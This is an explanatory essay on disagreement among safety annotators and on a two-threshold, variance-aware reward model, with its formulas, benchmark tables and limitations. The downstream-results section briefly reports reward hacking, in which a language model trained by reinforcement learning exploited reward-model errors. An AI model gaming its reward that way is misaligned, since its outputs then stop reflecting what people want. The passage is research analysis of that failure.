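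Anchoring affects similar kinds of rating. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an anchor gave scores closer to it than people who didn't, and their scores were generally more consistent. However, they were rating readability and coherence rather than safety. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggested labels for a deliberately ambiguous task.

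Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether example items shift safety ratings. PluriHarms doesn't provide one, because every rater saw the same two examples. The closest evidence concerns other changes to the task. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters who first drew on their own lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in a control group. Their labels also varied more, whereas an anchor tends to make ratings more alike.

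If anchoring does affect safety ratings, showing raters the same examples would raise their agreement even where the examples were wrong. High agreement among those raters would then be weak evidence that the labels are right. A developer could test for anchoring by showing different examples to randomly chosen groups of raters, then comparing how the groups label the same completions.

Examples in the instructions can also make the data less varied when people write reference completions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Blame the Annotator* that crowdworkers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions into the test questions they wrote. Red-teamers who see three examples about weapons might write many more about weapons.

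### Majority votes, disputed examples and graded labels

The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes: mistakes, which call for better training and checks; unclear rules, which need rewriting; and differences in values, which call for deliberation about whose views to include. The causes can be hard to tell apart, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

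To help find the cause, the team trains a simple model of each annotator from their past labels. The model predicts "unsafe" from concepts in the text, such as ammunition, so a developer can see which concepts each annotator treats as dangerous. The models matched the labels of AI annotators more than 80% of the time. A developer could use them to find the drug problem in the invented case, provided that only some raters had it.

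A majority vote works well when raters make mistakes independently. If five raters each have an 80% chance of labelling an example correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if a confusing rule about drugs reduces each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Voting can therefore remove random errors, which do less harm, while making errors concentrated in one topic worse.

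Dropping disputed examples removes many doubtful labels, but in PluriHarms it would remove mostly prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. If the disputes cluster in one subject, dropping them could also leave the safe and unsafe sets with different mixes of topics. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, annotators could instead label an answer "ambiguous", and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. This keeps the difficult cases but gives one person's judgement a lot of weight.

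Separate reference sets for different groups make sense where the groups clearly disagree. But in PluriHarms, raters' traits explained so little of the disagreement that sets for men and women, for example, would probably look much alike. Individuals differed more. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when Li and colleagues showed it 100 of that person's other ratings, and 25 points when they showed it average ratings instead. But few users would label 100 examples to get a personal filter. Smaller sets also give noisier means, and the developer still has to decide what to do when a completion is safe by one set and unsafe by another.

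Graded labels keep the split in the votes. If q is the share of raters who called an example safe and z is its embedding, the two means become

safe mean = sum of q × z / sum of q

unsafe mean = sum of (1 − q) × z / sum of (1 − q).

An example that three out of five people called safe counts 0.6 towards the safe mean and 0.4 towards the unsafe one. Disputed examples therefore affect the difference between the means less than unanimous ones do, and the developer doesn't have to discard them. PluriHarms provides some evidence for grading. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts differed from people's ratings by 40 points on average, slightly worse than random scores, while its probabilities differed by 36. But graded labels still contain any bias that most raters share. A share of 0.5 could also mean either that half the raters were sure the example was unsafe or that all of them found it borderline.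 To tell these cases apart, the developer needs ratings on a scale and a record of their spread.

Choosing among these remedies also means deciding what role the raters have. According to Coyne, raters can extend the developers' own judgement, provide evidence about facts or community views, or have authority. If they have authority, their decision gives the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with it.

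Each role requires different annotators and a different use of their labels. Annotators who extend the developers' judgement should be good at predicting it, and the developers can overrule them. Evidence about whether a dose is dangerous should come from people with medical knowledge, but a representative sample can provide evidence about what a community finds offensive. Coyne argues that annotators need to be a random or representative group to have authority, and that the developers probably have to agree to be bound by them. Majority rule is a natural starting point in that case, but a developer may need to give a minority group extra weight to be fair to it. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

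The same choice determines whether a developer may remove inconsistent raters. If the raters are only applying company policy, the developer can drop anyone who applies it badly. If they represent the public, removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters would exclude the views of the more lenient half and make the standard stricter.

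## A reward model with two quality thresholds: separating low scores from disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each completion a single number, so a middling score could mean that everyone found the completion mediocre, or that half the raters liked it and half hated it. Some reward models instead predict both the average and the spread of people's scores. In an early version, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a large spread is a sign of "hidden context", something that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data, such as who is judging.

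*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, by Fang, Han and colleagues, proves that pairwise comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, and adds two labels per completion to determine them. The "anchors" in the title are thresholds on the quality scale, not stored completions.

### Why comparisons aren't enough

The model treats people's scores for a completion as a bell curve with average r and spread s (the standard deviation). The probability that A beats B is

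P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Very different averages and spreads can give the same probability:

| Averages of A and B | Spreads of A and B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 76% |
| −4 and −5 | 1 and 1 | 76% |
| 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 76% |

The second row shows the familiar problem that the scores have no fixed zero. The third row shows a new problem, which arises because the spread is no longer fixed. It implies ten times as much disagreement as the first row, and no comparison could rule it out.

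Fang and colleagues prove this for a single shift or scaling applied to all the scores. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the shift and scaling could differ from prompt to prompt. If they did, a larger spread on one prompt wouldn't show that it divides people more than another. Using one network to score every prompt makes such differences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

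However, scaling all the spreads by the same factor does not change their order. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that models that predict a variance could identify responses that divided annotators. A developer who only wants to find contested completions may therefore not need the exact scale, but one who accepts or rejects completions at a fixed score needs it.

### How two thresholds fix both numbers

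Suppose each completion also has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and one for whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. The probabilities of a yes are

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that match q₁ and q₂. Solving the two equations gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

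With thresholds of −1 and 1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.52. The spread is 2 / 1.81 = 1.11, and the average is −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 = 0.42. The other rows apply the same formulas to different invented completions.

| Completion | Chance of being above −1 | Chance of being above 1 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| Middling, little disagreement | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 |
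| Middling, strong disagreement | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 3.95 |
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.02 | −1.69 | 1.31 |

An ordinary reward model would give the two middling completions the same score. One threshold wouldn't separate them reliably either, because a 90% chance of scoring above −1 is consistent with both an average of 0.28 with a spread of 1 and an average of 11.8 with a spread of 10. Safe RLHF needs only one threshold because its formula fixes the amount of noise in advance.

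The method depends on a single bell curve, which can't describe a completion that splits raters into two camps. If half the raters put a completion below the low threshold and the other half put it above the high one, both probabilities are 0.5, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. A developer would want to find this kind of completion.

### The training loss

Training combines a loss for the comparisons with a loss for the threshold labels. If c is the share of annotators who preferred A and p is the predicted probability that A wins, the comparison loss is

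−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p equals c, so a four-to-one vote counts differently from a unanimous one. The threshold labels put each completion in one of three bands. The probability is 1 − q₁ for the band below both thresholds, q₁ − q₂ for the middle band and q₂ for the top one. The threshold loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct band. Altogether,

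total loss = average comparison loss + λ × average threshold loss.

For the fairly good and the poor completion in the table, the formula gives the better one an 89% chance of winning. If four out of five annotators prefer it, the comparison loss is 0.535. If the better one is labeled as middle band and the poor one as bottom band, their threshold losses are 0.51 and 0.36, which average 0.43. Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for their language-model experiments, so the total loss is 0.535 + 0.043 = 0.578.

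### Results on general quality

Existing preference datasets mostly lack threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with three other models. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each answer on six qualities. For each model, they set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores, so the labels mark the worst quarter, the middle half and the best quarter of the training answers.

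The comparisons came from four datasets. People voted on pairs of answers in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and ten reward models voted in PersonalLLM. The training sets ranged from about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. The team discarded pairs with evenly split votes, so its study of disagreement excluded the most divided comparisons.

The table shows some of the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The baselines are an ordinary reward model trained on vote shares, another trained on majority votes, and a model that predicts a spread without threshold labels.

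| Size and training data | Vote shares | Majority votes | Spread only | Skywork labels | DeepSeek-Pro labels | DeepSeek-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
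| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

The best of the three two-threshold versions beats every baseline in all eight rows, but choosing the best of three gives it an advantage. All three versions beat every baseline in only four rows. The largest gains are on MultiPref, the smallest dataset. Gains are smaller on PPE Preference, which uses people's votes on chatbot answers. With the 8B model and HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 60.4% for the best baseline to between 61.3% and 61.8%.

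The team also measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. With the 8B model and MultiPref, the two-threshold models scored 0.151 to 0.164 on RewardBench, compared with 0.178 for the best baseline. With HelpSteer2 the results were mixed, with the two-threshold models scoring 0.117 to 0.132 and the best baseline 0.119.

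The method seems to need fairly few threshold labels. In tests with the 1B model, using only half of them reduced accuracy only slightly. In a simulation, the method still beat the spread-only model after the team randomly changed up to 40% of the labels, though the simulation didn't test errors tied to a topic.

### Does the spread measure disagreement?

Accuracy and calibration test the predicted winner, not the predicted spread. The best evidence for the spread comes from the simulation, where Fang and colleagues knew the true average and spread and the method recovered both. On real data, they show that adding threshold labels weakened the strong correlation between the average and the spread. That is encouraging, but the correlation could weaken even if neither number tracks disagreement.

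The proof also assumes that the threshold labels and the votes come from the same bell curve, as they do in the simulation. In the experiments, each threshold label came from a single Skywork score, and Skywork gives a completion the same score every time, however much people disagree about it. A network that predicted Skywork perfectly would therefore fit the threshold labels best with a spread near zero, even for a completion that divides people evenly.

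Information about disagreement therefore enters only through the vote shares. The learned spread probably mixes disagreement with the network's uncertainty about how the label source would score a completion. *RewardUQ* (2026) treats noise in people's choices and a reward model's uncertainty as separate quantities. More training data can reduce the model's uncertainty, but not the disagreement between people.

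Fang and colleagues tried scoring each completion by a percentile of its predicted curve. A low percentile penalises a large spread; at the 10th, the score is r − 1.28s. The middling completion with strong disagreement would get −5.06, below the poor completion at −3.36. In best-of-N sampling, lower percentiles led to better answers. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), such a penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward model's own uncertainty. The improvement may therefore come from avoiding answers that the reward model can't score reliably, rather than from avoiding answers that people disagree about.

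The other downstream results also favour the method. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and to train a 1B language model by reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the answers. The two-threshold models did best at choosing answers, and reinforcement learning with them stayed stable. With the majority-vote and spread-only models, the language model's answers soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, where the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. No people judged these answers, so some of the advantage could reflect biases that the reward models share.

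### The label source can do better alone

Fang and colleagues also tested the three label sources directly. The last column gives the range for the models in the table above.

| Label source | RewardBench accuracy on its own | Accuracy of models trained with its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 93.1% | 67.0–88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 55.6–88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 58.6–87.6% |

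Skywork has only 3 billion parameters, but it beat every other model tested, including those with 8 billion. It had a large advantage because Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had trained it on 26 million selected comparisons. A developer who wanted only the highest accuracy could use Skywork without the new training.

Some models outscored the DeepSeek judges that labelled their data. With HelpSteer2, the 8B model trained on Flash's labels scored 87.6%, compared with 81.7% for Flash itself. But the same model scored 88.2% when trained without any threshold labels, so those labels can't explain its lead.

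The calibration results support the new training more strongly. On PPE Preference, Skywork's Brier score was 0.252, slightly worse than always answering 50%, while the 8B models trained with its labels scored 0.228 and 0.230.

The baselines received no information from Skywork or DeepSeek, so the two-threshold models may have improved because they learned from stronger models rather than because they separated the average from the spread. Training an ordinary reward model with a fixed spread on the same labels would test this. If it improved as much, the separation would have added little.

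### What a safety version would need

None of these experiments shows that the method can tell safe completions from unsafe ones. Safety makes up only 10% of the DeepSeek judges' total score, while instruction-following and factual correctness make up 25% each. If a judge gives clear, accurate bomb instructions 1 for safety and 10 for everything else, the total is 9.1. A refusal that gets 1 for both instruction-following and completeness and 10 for everything else totals 5.95. The instructions could therefore land in the top quarter and the refusal in the bottom quarter.

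RewardBench includes safety comparisons, but Fang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Reporting safety accuracy separately would be an easy first check, because a reward model's ability can vary greatly by task. Liu and colleagues report that Skywork's 3B model scored 93.1 for safety on RewardBench's second version but only 45.6 for following precise instructions. Even a high safety score on such a test shows only that a model can pick the safer of two answers.

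The thresholds would need to come from a written policy instead of percentiles. With percentiles, a quarter of the training answers would pass the high threshold even if all of them were dangerous. A developer could define the low threshold as "doesn't clearly break the policy" and the high one as "safe to send without review", then have people apply both.

Each completion would also need several raters, and even ten would give only a rough estimate. If nine put it above the low threshold and three above the high one, the formulas give the earlier average of 0.42 and spread of 1.11. If only eight put it above the low threshold, with still three above the high one, the average falls to 0.23 and the spread rises to 1.46. A network can reduce this noise by learning from many similar completions, but the developer should keep the individual votes, including even splits, and check the predicted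 spread against new votes. The spread still wouldn't show why raters disagreed.

If the spread passed that check, a filter could block completions with a low average and a small spread, and send those with a large spread to a human reviewer. The developer would still have to measure the false-safe rate on completions from the current model, since a completion that every rater wrongly considers safe would have a high average and almost no spread.
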